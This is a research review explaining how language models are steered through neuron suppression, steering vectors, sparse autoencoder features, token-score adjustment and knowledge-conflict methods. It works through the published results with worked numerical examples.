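A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often serves several functions. Suppose a neuron is active on both slang and units of measurement. Switching it off might make an explanation of photosynthesis more formal, but the model might also confuse milligrams with milliliters. A method that selects neurons by their activity on informal text cannot detect this second function.

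*Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of overlap in LLaMA-3 8B. It compared the neurons that mattered when the model changed a sentence's style with those that mattered when it changed the content but kept the style. About a quarter of the style neurons were also sensitive to content.

Suppressing neurons can severely damage a model's general ability. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues tested several earlier neuron methods and measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. One method, H-Neurons, turned down only 68 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which cut false answers from 17.8 to 0.3 percent but lowered general ability from 73.1 to 55.7. Another, AurA, was designed to reduce toxic language. When they applied it to harmful requests, Llama-3-8B's compliance fell from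 14 percent to zero, but its general ability fell from 68.9 to 12.3, leaving it hardly able to comply with harmless requests.

Switching off neurons can also improve the ability they were thought to support. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used entropy to find neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for six emotions and four rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy at recognizing eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.7 points for humor. The researchers suggest that other parts of the model take over when the neurons are completely switched off.

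Their alternative, adaptive masking, only weakens the neurons:

*n*<sub>new</sub> = *n* × (1 − *α* × *A* / *A*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *n* is the neuron's activation, *A* its average activation, *A*<sub>max</sub> the maximum, and *α* sets the strength. If *α* is 0.6, a neuron whose average is half the maximum keeps 70 percent of its activation. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the program selects neurons more strictly, raises *α* and tries again. Accuracy on the final test then fell in all ten categories, by 4.3 to 14.3 points.

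This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a procedure that increases the masking until accuracy falls will tend to find a fall. The method also draws on the top 10 percent of neurons, ranked by a different measure, while the entropy method took 1 percent, so the gentler masking may not explain the difference in results. The evidence would be more convincing if masking the neurons for anger hurt recognition of anger much more than recognition of sadness. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in models that process sound, where switching off one emotion's neurons mainly hurt recognition of that emotion and left recognition of the others largely intact.

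### Moving neurons toward target values

Setting a neuron to zero is crude because zero may not be its normal value in either style. For example, if a neuron averages 0.2 on formal sentences and 0.5 on informal ones, zero is too low for both, and making a formal sentence informal would mean raising the neuron's value.

Kong and colleagues therefore shift neurons toward the target style. Their method, NAM-TST, starts from 500 pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles:

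1. Calculate each neuron's activation on both versions and subtract to get the difference, *Δ*.
2. Multiply *Δ* by a measure of the neuron's sensitivity during a style-transfer task, and keep the top 10 percent of neurons.
3. While the model writes, add *λΔ* to each of these neurons. For those that also carry content, scale the addition according to their sensitivity to content.

Kong and colleagues set *λ* to 5, so the neuron in the example would rise by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, from 0.2 to 1.7, well past its average of 0.5 on informal text. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the model's last layer, whereas the earlier methods used feed-forward neurons. Adding fixed amounts to some of these coordinates is the same as adding a steering vector that is zero in all the others, so NAM-TST has more in common with steering vectors than with switching neurons off.

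The reported gains are large. Kong and colleagues' method made modern sentences Shakespearean 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.1 percent for sNeuron-TST, and formal sentences informal 28.0 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent. But they copied the sNeuron-TST scores from the earlier paper and tested their own method with a classifier they trained themselves and, for most tasks, a cleaned version of the test data. Some of the gap may come from these differences.

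A comparison within the paper's own experiments is more reliable. On the modern-to-Shakespearean task, leaving the content-carrying neurons alone gave 69.2 percent and adjusting them gave 72.6 percent, with almost no change in how well the meaning was preserved. Neurons with two functions can therefore be useful for steering if the adjustment accounts for both.

### Weighing the benefit against the damage

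CANS, which Wu, Xie and colleagues published in October 2026, measures this trade-off for every feed-forward neuron in the model. It scales each neuron by a coefficient and estimates how much a small change to that coefficient would help the target behavior and how much it would disturb everything else.

To estimate the benefit, Wu and colleagues collect responses from the model and mark the words they want to make more or less likely. For safety, the wanted words are the first ones that signal a refusal in each of 256 responses, such as "not ethical." For toxicity, the unwanted words are insults. The benefit *g* of a neuron is how fast the log-probability of the wanted words rises, or that of the unwanted words falls, as the neuron's coefficient increases. If *g* is negative, turning the neuron down helps.

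The method estimates the damage by having the model continue Wikipedia passages and measuring how sensitive the probabilities of those continuations are to each neuron. The damage estimate for a neuron, *F*, is the average of the squared sensitivity, plus a small constant that prevents extreme changes to neurons with almost no measured effect. Because this uses ordinary text, nobody has to list the abilities to protect.

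If *d* is the change in a neuron's coefficient, the problem is to make

sum of *g* × *d* over all neurons

as large as possible while keeping

½ × sum of *F* × *d*<sup>2</sup> over all neurons

within a budget *ε*. At the best solution, the last bit of budget must buy the same benefit at every neuron, or else moving some budget from one neuron to another would help. The benefit of a tiny further change is *g* and its cost is *Fd*, so *g* / (*Fd*) must be the same everywhere. This means that *d* is proportional to *g* / *F*, and using up the whole budget fixes the size:

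*d* = *c* × *g* / *F*, where *c* = √( 2*ε* / sum of *g*<sup>2</sup>/*F* )

In an example with three neurons and a budget of 0.12, the sum of *g*<sup>2</sup>/*F* is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so *c* is √(0.24 / 6) = 0.2.

| Neuron | Benefit *g* | Cost *F* | Change *d* | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Neurons 1 and 2 help equally, but neuron 2 does four times as much damage, so it is changed only a quarter as much as neuron 1. The total benefit is 1.2. Changing all three neurons by 0.2 in the helpful direction would use the same budget but give a benefit of only 1.0.

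The formula relies on approximations that are most accurate for small changes. In the safety and toxicity experiments, Wu and colleagues therefore limit the coefficients to between 0.25 and 1.75, so no neuron is switched off completely.

#### How well does it work?

The table compares CANS with the unmodified model, LoRA fine-tuning, and a simpler version of CANS that scales the neurons with the largest benefits by the same amount and ignores the damage. Each cell shows the rate of bad behavior (lower is better), followed by general ability.

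| Task and model | Unmodified | Fine-tuning | Benefit only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama-3-8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 2.8 / 65.1 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
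| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

Accounting for the damage helps. CANS kept more general ability than the benefit-only version in all six cases, and its rate of bad behavior was lower in five and almost the same in the sixth. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both methods use the same responses and the same marked words.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less fair. Wu and colleagues stopped fine-tuning early if the model's general ability or its rate of bad behavior fell below that of the CANS version. On toxicity, even the unmodified Llama-2 had less general ability than the CANS version, so this rule would have ended almost any training run at the first check. The reported model had trained for only three of a possible 30 passes through the data. For CANS, they tried several budgets and reported the one with the least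 bad behavior. The results show that CANS can compete with light fine-tuning, but not that it beats fine-tuning at its best.

The fall in false answers from 17.8 to 0.8 percent could come at least partly from the model declining to answer more often. The score counts any answer that a judge model rates as truthful, and one of the paper's examples of a truthful response is "I don't know." On Qwen3-4B, none of the methods in the table reduced false answers by more than four points.

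Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B for truthfulness, then toxicity, then safety, starting each stage from the result of the previous one. CANS reduced general ability less than fine-tuning did, even though they measured the effect of switching off each neuron on general ability only once, on the original model.

CANS considers the damage from each neuron separately, so it can miss cases where two changes are harmless alone but harmful together. It also needs words that mark the target behavior. Refusals and insults have obvious ones, but formality depends on sentence structure as much as on vocabulary. Wu and colleagues did not test such a style, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the teacher's formal explanation.

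## How do changes to activations or token scores steer a model as it runs?

Switching off neurons can damage a model because one neuron often serves several functions. A steering vector shifts all of a layer's activations in one direction while the model runs, without the need to pick out neurons, and a program can change the size of the shift from one request to the next. A program can also leave the activations alone and change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

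### Computing a steering vector

The simplest recipe, difference in means, has four steps:

1. Collect texts that have the target trait and texts that lack it, ideally in pairs with the same content.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. While the model writes, add this difference, times a strength, to the activations at that layer.

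In symbols,

*v* = (average *h* with the trait) − (average *h* without it)

*h*<sub>steered</sub> = *h* + *m v*

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two formal explanations give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Casual versions of the same explanations give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). If the model's activations are (2, 2) when it starts to explain photosynthesis, adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 moves them to (3.5, 1.5), which is within the range of the formal examples. A strength of 2 moves them to (8, 0), where both values are outside the range of all four texts.

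Pairing the texts keeps other differences out of the vector. If the formal texts were all about biology and the casual ones about football, adding the vector might make the model write about biology.

### Training a vector

Averaging finds how two kinds of text differ inside the model, without testing whether adding the difference makes the model write the intended kind. Training can optimize a vector for that effect directly. AXBENCH (Wu et al.) includes a "supervised steering vector," which is in effect supervised fine-tuning of a single vector. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts the vector to make sample answers containing the target concept more likely.

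ReFT-r1, a method from the same paper, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it. It scores how strongly the concept is present at each token by taking the dot product of the vector with the token's activations and setting negative values to zero. During training, the average of the highest scores in the text sets the steering strength. After training, the vector can show where the concept appears in a text.

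Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on pairs of answers, as DPO does. Their method, RePS, used 72 pairs per concept, each with an ordinary answer *o* and a steered answer *s* to the same request. With the vector added, training widens the gap

(*k* / length of *s*) × log *P*(*s*) − (1 / length of *o*) × log *P*(*o*)

where *k* is at least 1 and grows as the steered answer becomes less likely under the original model. DPO keeps a model close to its original behavior, but RePS drops that restraint because the target is often something the original model would hardly ever write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

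RePS also trains the vector for the reverse case, in which the program removes the vector's direction from the activations and the model should favor the ordinary answer. In the two-number example, removing (3, −1) from (2, 2) leaves (0.8, 2.4), which has no component in that direction. This training lets the same vector suppress a concept as well as add it. In tests of suppression, the vector kept working under jailbreaks that got around a written instruction.

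Trained vectors can steer much better than vectors computed by averaging activations. On ten AXBENCH concepts in Gemma-2-9B, *Why Steering Works* (Xu et al.) reports an overall score of 1.56 out of 2 for a trained RePS vector and 1.06 for a difference-in-means vector.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The methods above start with a concept and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds a large collection of directions first, and someone works out afterward what they mean. Researchers train it to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time:

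*h* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *f*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub> + …

where each *d* is a direction, or feature, and nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one token. This needs plenty of text but no labels. A language model then reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of it. To steer, a program adds the chosen *d* to the activations, just as it would add any other vector.

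Choosing the right feature is difficult. A feature's description covers the texts that activate it, which needn't match what the model writes when a program turns the feature up. The collection may also have no feature for the tone a teacher wants. AXBENCH found these features less effective for steering than difference in means, though a reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that they can beat simple baselines.

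### Do readers notice the change in style?

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, computed vectors for sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean English. They averaged the activations for one style and subtracted the average for all the others, so they didn't need paired texts. They also trained a separate vector to reproduce each of hundreds of sentences, then averaged those vectors. Training took 100 to 150 hours per dataset, compared with at most eight hours to record activations, and the trained vectors steered sentiment less strongly. Whether training helps depends on what the vector learns to do, and reproducing single sentences is an indirect way to learn a style.

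The vectors affected answers to questions such as "How do you define art?" but made no notable difference to factual ones such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", where a short answer leaves little room for style.

Konen and colleagues measured these effects with automatic classifiers. For the follow-up *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate texts from a version of Llama-3-8B. The model answered 19 prompts with vectors for six emotions added to every layer at strengths from 0 to 0.35. The table shows the average rating of the intended emotion on a scale from 0 to 7.

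| Emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People clearly noticed five of the six emotions. But the texts started getting harder to understand at a strength of about 0.15, so the largest effects in the table come from writing that had already lost some clarity. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell.

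The vectors also added unintended emotions. Readers saw more disgust and sadness, as well as more anger, in texts steered toward anger. The classifier mostly labeled these texts as disgust, and its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. A test that relied on the classifier would therefore have made the anger vector look nearly useless. Steering toward surprise failed with both the readers and the classifier. Surprise had far more example texts than fear or disgust, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure.

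### Steering three attention heads

Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspected that this is why strong steering garbles the text, so they looked for a narrower place to intervene. Each attention block has several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. The researchers computed a vector for each of six personas, including "humorous" and "evil," and measured how much each head contributed to it.

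For every persona, the same three attention heads stood out in each model, namely heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the persona vector only at these heads usually gave more of the trait for the same loss of coherence. Among Qwen answers that scored at least 80 out of 100 for coherence, the average attainable humor score was 60.7 when steering the three heads and 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block. Steering the heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were the tests that aimed to make the model evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up.

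To test whether the heads are necessary, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to adopt each persona and switched heads off. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and scores on the MMLU test of general knowledge held steady. This is good evidence that a few heads matter a great deal for persona, but weaker evidence that three heads alone control it, because the experiment also switched off heads in layers 15 and 19. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the important heads were spread over several layers.

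The study also found that MMLU is poor at detecting broken text. Residual-stream steering changed the score by no more than 0.5 percent for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the writing incoherent. This is presumably because MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the model only has to pick a letter.

### Can a vector carry an explicit instruction?

An instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" is more exact than a persona, which affects the whole answer. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for such instructions from pairs of requests. Each pair contained a plain request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi," and the same request with an added instruction, such as to answer in JSON. The vector for an instruction was the average difference between the paired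 requests' activations at the last token.

For format instructions, they set the strength afresh at each token:

*m* = (average of *h* · *u* on requests with the instruction) − (current *h* · *u*)

where *u* is the vector scaled to length 1. If requests for JSON average 6 along this direction and the current activation is at 2, the program adds 4. If it is already at 6, the program adds nothing, which guards against overshooting.

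In a test of four small models on format instructions from IFEval, the models met the required format about 10 percent of the time with neither the written instruction nor a steering vector, and about 30 percent of the time with the vector alone. With the written instruction alone, they met it 60 to 90 percent of the time, and adding the vector noticeably improved the results for two of the four models. A vector is therefore a poor substitute for a written instruction, but it can reinforce one.

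A vector averaged across requests can't capture some instructions. One type requires the answer to end with a particular sentence, but that sentence differs from request to request, so the average doesn't specify which sentence to use. For other instructions, the vector captures only loose associations. The vector for answering in Urdu made the tokens "Islam" and "Pakistan" more likely, whereas the JSON vector made brackets and the word "json" more likely.

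#### Length and particular words

Length suits a vector better because it comes in degrees. The researchers computed a single vector for brevity and applied it at several strengths. For a request to write a movie plot, Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, gave these answers:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

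The vector can shorten an answer but doesn't specify a number of sentences. When the prompt set a maximum length, from one sentence to five, adding the vector at strength 20 raised compliance at every limit.

To make a model include a word, Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector for that word from 20 examples. To exclude a word, they subtracted its vector. They did this because the vector for "do not use the word *step*" made "step" more likely, since the instruction itself mentions the word. In one example, subtraction removed "step" from an answer where the written instruction had failed.

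Steering made the answers slightly less complete and relevant on average, by about as much as writing the instruction did. In a few cases the model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

### Why does too much strength ruin the text?

Too much strength increases preference, the model's lean toward the trait, at the expense of utility, its ability to write a sensible answer. Xu and colleagues put both on a log-odds scale, where *A*<sub>+</sub> is the prewritten answer with the trait and *A*<sub>−</sub> is its opposite:

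preference log-odds = log( *P*(*A*<sub>+</sub>) / *P*(*A*<sub>−</sub>) )

utility log-odds = log( *U* / (1 − *U*) ), where *U* = *P*(*A*<sub>+</sub>) + *P*(*A*<sub>−</sub>)

In the earlier restaurant example, the preference log-odds rise from 1.10 to 2.20, while the utility log-odds fall from −3.18 to −6.91.

#### The measured curves

Vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes all follow the pattern described earlier. As strength increases, preference rises in nearly a straight line, bends, and then flattens. Utility peaks near zero strength and falls until it also levels off. Beyond the bend, more strength mostly reduces utility without increasing preference much.

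#### The proposed explanation

Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary activations lie on or near a manifold, a small region of the space of possible activations. The model's later layers learned to process activations from this region. A small push keeps an activation close to the manifold, but a large one moves it too far away for those layers to process reliably, as with the jump to (8, 0) in the two-number example.

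They express this with a validity factor *D*, which is 1 near the region and shrinks with distance from it:

*D*(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*<sub>0</sub>)² / *L*)<sup>−*p*</sup>

preference log-odds = (*a m* + *c*) × *D*(*m*) + *b*

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region, and *L* and *p* control how quickly validity falls. Utility has a similar formula without the *a m* term, so steering can only lower it, by reducing validity. The table uses the invented values *L* = 4, *p* = 0.5, *a* = 1, and zero for the rest.

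| Strength *m* | Validity *D* | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

The first unit of strength adds 0.89 to preference, but going from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 and almost halves the validity.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, usually accounting for over 95 percent of the variation. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, counting separate values of *m*<sub>0</sub>, *L* and *p* for positive and negative strengths, and other smooth formulas could presumably fit as well. The team also assumed that the region exists and inferred validity from the curves, so a good fit doesn't show that activations left the region. Izawa and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that steering amplifies unrelated information in the residual stream along with the trait. Both explanations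 could be partly right, and the curves are solid evidence of the trade-off either way.

### When do steering vectors fail?

A steering strength that works for one request can fail for another. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested this on 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model marked each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). As the strength rose, the success rate climbed and then fell. For some concepts, answers went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths, while others had a wide usable range. The prompt also affected the results, but less than the concept did.

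The table shows success rates for difference-in-means vectors, averaged over all the strengths tested.

| Model | Surface features, such as emojis | Moves in the answer, such as asking a question | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

These rates understate what a careful user could achieve, because they include results from steering strengths that were obviously too low or too high. The gap between columns is more informative. Although surface features are the easiest constraints for a program to check, they are the hardest of the three for a vector to produce. This fits the modest results Stolfo and colleagues had with formats and PSR's difficulty with exact instructions.

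Steering strengths don't carry over between methods or models either. On two of the models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed strengths about 20 times those of difference-in-means vectors.

Fan and colleagues found that steering failures are partly predictable. They compared the activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of an answer, and trained a classifier to predict the outcome. On concepts it hadn't seen, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was best at spotting over-steering, and often mistook a success for under-steering. When they used it to decide which steering strengths to try first, they found a working strength about 98 percent as often as with an exhaustive search, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. Some tuning is still necessary, and the largest model they tested had only 3 billion parameters.

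### Changing the scores of the next token

A program can steer a model by changing the scores used to pick the next token, without accessing the model's internals. Older methods use extra models to compute the changes. DExperts, for example, trains one model on text with the wanted trait and another on text with the unwanted one, then raises the scores of tokens to which the first model gives a higher probability than the second does. In January 2026, An and colleagues introduced SWAI, which replaces the extra models with word counts.

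SWAI first builds a table of scores from labeled texts. Suppose "therefore" appears 40 times in 10,000 formal tokens and 10 times in 10,000 casual ones. Leaving out a small smoothing term, its log-odds score is

log(40 / 9,960) − log(10 / 9,990) = 1.39

A rare word that appears four times in the formal texts and once in the casual ones also gets 1.39, but with much less evidence. SWAI therefore divides each score by its estimated error, which is √(1/40 + 1/10) for "therefore" and √(1/4 + 1/1) for the rare word. The final scores are 3.9 for "therefore" and 1.2 for the rare word.

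While the model writes, the program repeats three steps for each token:

1. Take the model's 100 most likely next tokens.
2. Select the 50 of these with the highest scores in the table.
3. Add 1.5 to the model's own scores for those 50, and pick the next token as usual.

In the earlier example, "food," "chemical" and "sugar" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 after "Plants turn sunlight into." If only "chemical" gets the bonus, its score becomes 2.5 and its probability rises from 24 to 59 percent, while the probability of "food" falls from 67 to 36 percent. Since the program only boosts tokens that are already likely, it can't force in a formal word that makes no sense there.

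An and colleagues tested SWAI on Llama-3.1-8B. When the model rewrote news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers, GPT-4o judged 84.5 percent of the results to be at the intended level with SWAI, compared with 37.1 percent with prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2 and 56.7 percent. But this was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether SWAI would beat a prompt on an ordinary chat model.

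Altering the table gives better evidence that the word counts, rather than the bonus alone, steer the model. Shuffling the scores among tokens cut accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the advanced table to aim for elementary text cut accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. Human readers could also tell the levels apart, though less reliably than GPT-4o. Three annotators identified the intended level in 78 percent of elementary texts, 63 percent of intermediate ones and 73 percent of advanced ones, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing.

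A moderate strength works best here too. On reading level, a bonus of 1 gave 64.7 percent accuracy and 1.5 gave 84.5 percent, but accuracy fell again at 2 and 2.5. On politeness, even the standard bonus gave a perplexity of 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting, a sign of less natural text.

SWAI needs no access to activations and no search for the right layer, but its table gives each token the same score in every context. That suits control of reading level, which depends heavily on vocabulary, but scores based on word counts can't make a model stop after three bullet points.

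## How can a model be made to follow one source of knowledge over another?

Suppose the teacher's textbook page has a misprint and reads "Plants release nitrogen during photosynthesis." A student pastes the page into a prompt and asks which gas plants release. The model will answer "nitrogen" if it follows the page and "oxygen" if it follows what it learned in training. Researchers call this disagreement between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge a knowledge conflict.

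The better answer depends on the goal. A company whose prices changed last week wants the model to use the document. A search service that retrieves unreliable web pages may want it to rely on stored knowledge. A developer whose model learned an outdated fact may want to replace it, so that the model gives the new answer with no document in the prompt. In the first two cases the model has access to both answers, and steering only has to make it favor one. Replacing a fact is harder, because the model has to use the new fact wherever it would have used the old one.

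### Wording, order and instructions

Retrieval adds a fact to the prompt, but the model may still answer from memory, depending largely on how the prompt presents the fact. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about the colors of familiar things. The model followed the claim 90 percent of the time with wording such as "The grass is definitely purple," but only 14 percent of the time with "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Some signs of confidence had little effect, though. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of about one percentage point.

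When a prompt contains conflicting pieces of evidence, models tend to favor whichever comes first, according to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026). To counter this, the paper proposes shifting the model's activations back toward a neutral average.

An explicit instruction to use the document can help a great deal or do harm. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3-8B on two kinds of conflict. In their own test set, CoFaithfulQA, the documents are accurate and the model's stored answers are wrong. They built it by asking the model each question several times without a document and keeping the questions where its usual answer contradicted the evidence. ConFiQA, an older set, uses invented documents that contradict true facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each source. The CoFaithfulQA figures are averages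 over its six parts, and the ConFiQA figures are for its simplest questions.

| Method | CoFaithfulQA, document | CoFaithfulQA, stored | ConFiQA, document | ConFiQA, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document alone | 63.4 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Document and instruction | 55.6 | 7.9 | 66.2 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 78.0 | 5.0 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 81.2 | 3.7 |

The instruction tells the model to answer from the document and presents the document as someone's opinion. It worked very well on invented documents. On accurate documents, answers matched each source less often, so more of them matched neither. Fine-tuning improved the results on both sets of documents.

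### Switching off the layers that recall facts

ParamMute, the method in the last row of the table, weakens the model's recall of stored facts. Huang and colleagues measured the share of neurons that were active in each feed-forward block while the model wrote. In some of the middle and deep layers, more neurons were active when the answer contradicted the document. They chose the eight of the 32 layers where this difference was largest and set all the neurons in their feed-forward blocks to zero.

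They then fine-tuned the model to answer from documents. One part of the training makes the right answer *y* more likely given the question *q* and the document *d*. The other reduces

max(0, *γ* − log *P*(*y* | *q*, *d*) + log *P*(*y* | *q*))

which is zero once the document makes the right answer sufficiently more likely than it was without the document. The margin *γ* sets how much is sufficient. For example, let *γ* be 1 and suppose the right answer has a probability of 20 percent without the document. If the document raises it to 30 percent, the log of the ratio is 0.41 and the loss is about 0.6. If the document raises it to 60 percent, the log of the ratio is 1.10 and there is no loss.

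Either half of the method produces most of its effect alone. On CoFaithfulQA, when the layers were switched off without any training, 68.6 percent of answers matched the document and 6.3 percent matched the model's stored answers. Training without switching off any layers gave 69.5 and 7.0 percent. Compared with training alone, doing both reduced stored answers by less than one percentage point and barely increased matches with the document. The choice of layers matters somewhat, since switching off random ones before the same training gave 67.7 and 7.2 percent.

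The method has clear drawbacks. When Huang and colleagues switched off ten layers, the model also became much worse at using the document. Without a document, the finished model gave the right answers an extremely low probability, as expected from a loss that rewards this. ParamMute suits a system that always retrieves something, but would be a bad choice for a general assistant. *SPARK* (2026) takes a gentler approach, using reinforcement learning to find how much each layer's feed-forward block should contribute. It reports consistent gains on Qwen and Llama models, mostly on question-answering tests, and leaves noisier real-world retrieval for later work.

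### Steering toward either source

Suppressing recall helps only when the document deserves trust. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, introduced SpARE, an early method that can push a model either way. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder:

1. Give the model questions with conflicting passages, and separate the cases where it followed the passage from those where it answered from memory.
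2. Find the features, at the last token of the prompt, whose values best predict which source the model will follow.
3. To get stored answers, subtract the features that go with following the passage and add the ones that go with memory. To get the passage's answers, do the reverse.

The size of each edit depends on the current activations. If a "passage" feature usually has a value of 3 when the model follows the passage but is now at 2, SpARE subtracts only 2, because there is no more to remove. If a "memory" feature usually has a value of 4 and is now at 1, SpARE adds 3. A separate multiplier then scales the whole edit. Both the subtraction and the addition are necessary. With subtraction alone, the model gave neither the passage's answer nor the memorized one, and with addition alone, it did worse than with no steering.

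Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, two sets of questions with altered passages. In one NQ-Swap passage, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes, and a MacNoise passage names "Cindy Bond" instead of Wilhelm Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics. Both sets have become common tests for steering. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used them to test a method that selects which layers to steer. The table shows how often Llama3-8B gave exactly the intended answer.

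| Method | NQ-Swap, stored | NQ-Swap, passage | MacNoise, stored | MacNoise, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

The worked examples show the model answering similar questions from the intended source. They require only a prompt, and in three of the four columns they came within about four points of SpARE, but in the last column they did worse than no steering. Context-aware decoding compares the token probabilities with and without the passage, much as *DIAL* does with and without an instruction. It was more reliable than the worked examples but usually weaker.

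#### One direction for both sources

In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues described a simpler method in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They ran each question through the model with and without a conflicting passage before it. Their steering vector is the average activations without the passage minus the average with it. They computed this vector at the layer where the two averages differ most in direction, and added it at that layer, only at the last token of the prompt. A positive strength should favor stored knowledge, and a negative one should favor the passage. The table shows how often each model gave the intended answer before and after steering, on questions it could answer correctly without a passage.

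| Model | NQ-Swap, stored | NQ-Swap, passage | MacNoise, stored | MacNoise, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 | 46.1 → 57.5 | 27.3 → 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 | 50.8 → 54.5 | 22.2 → 35.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 45.5 → 76.9 | 25.4 → 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 | 50.3 → 61.6 | 23.8 → 31.1 |

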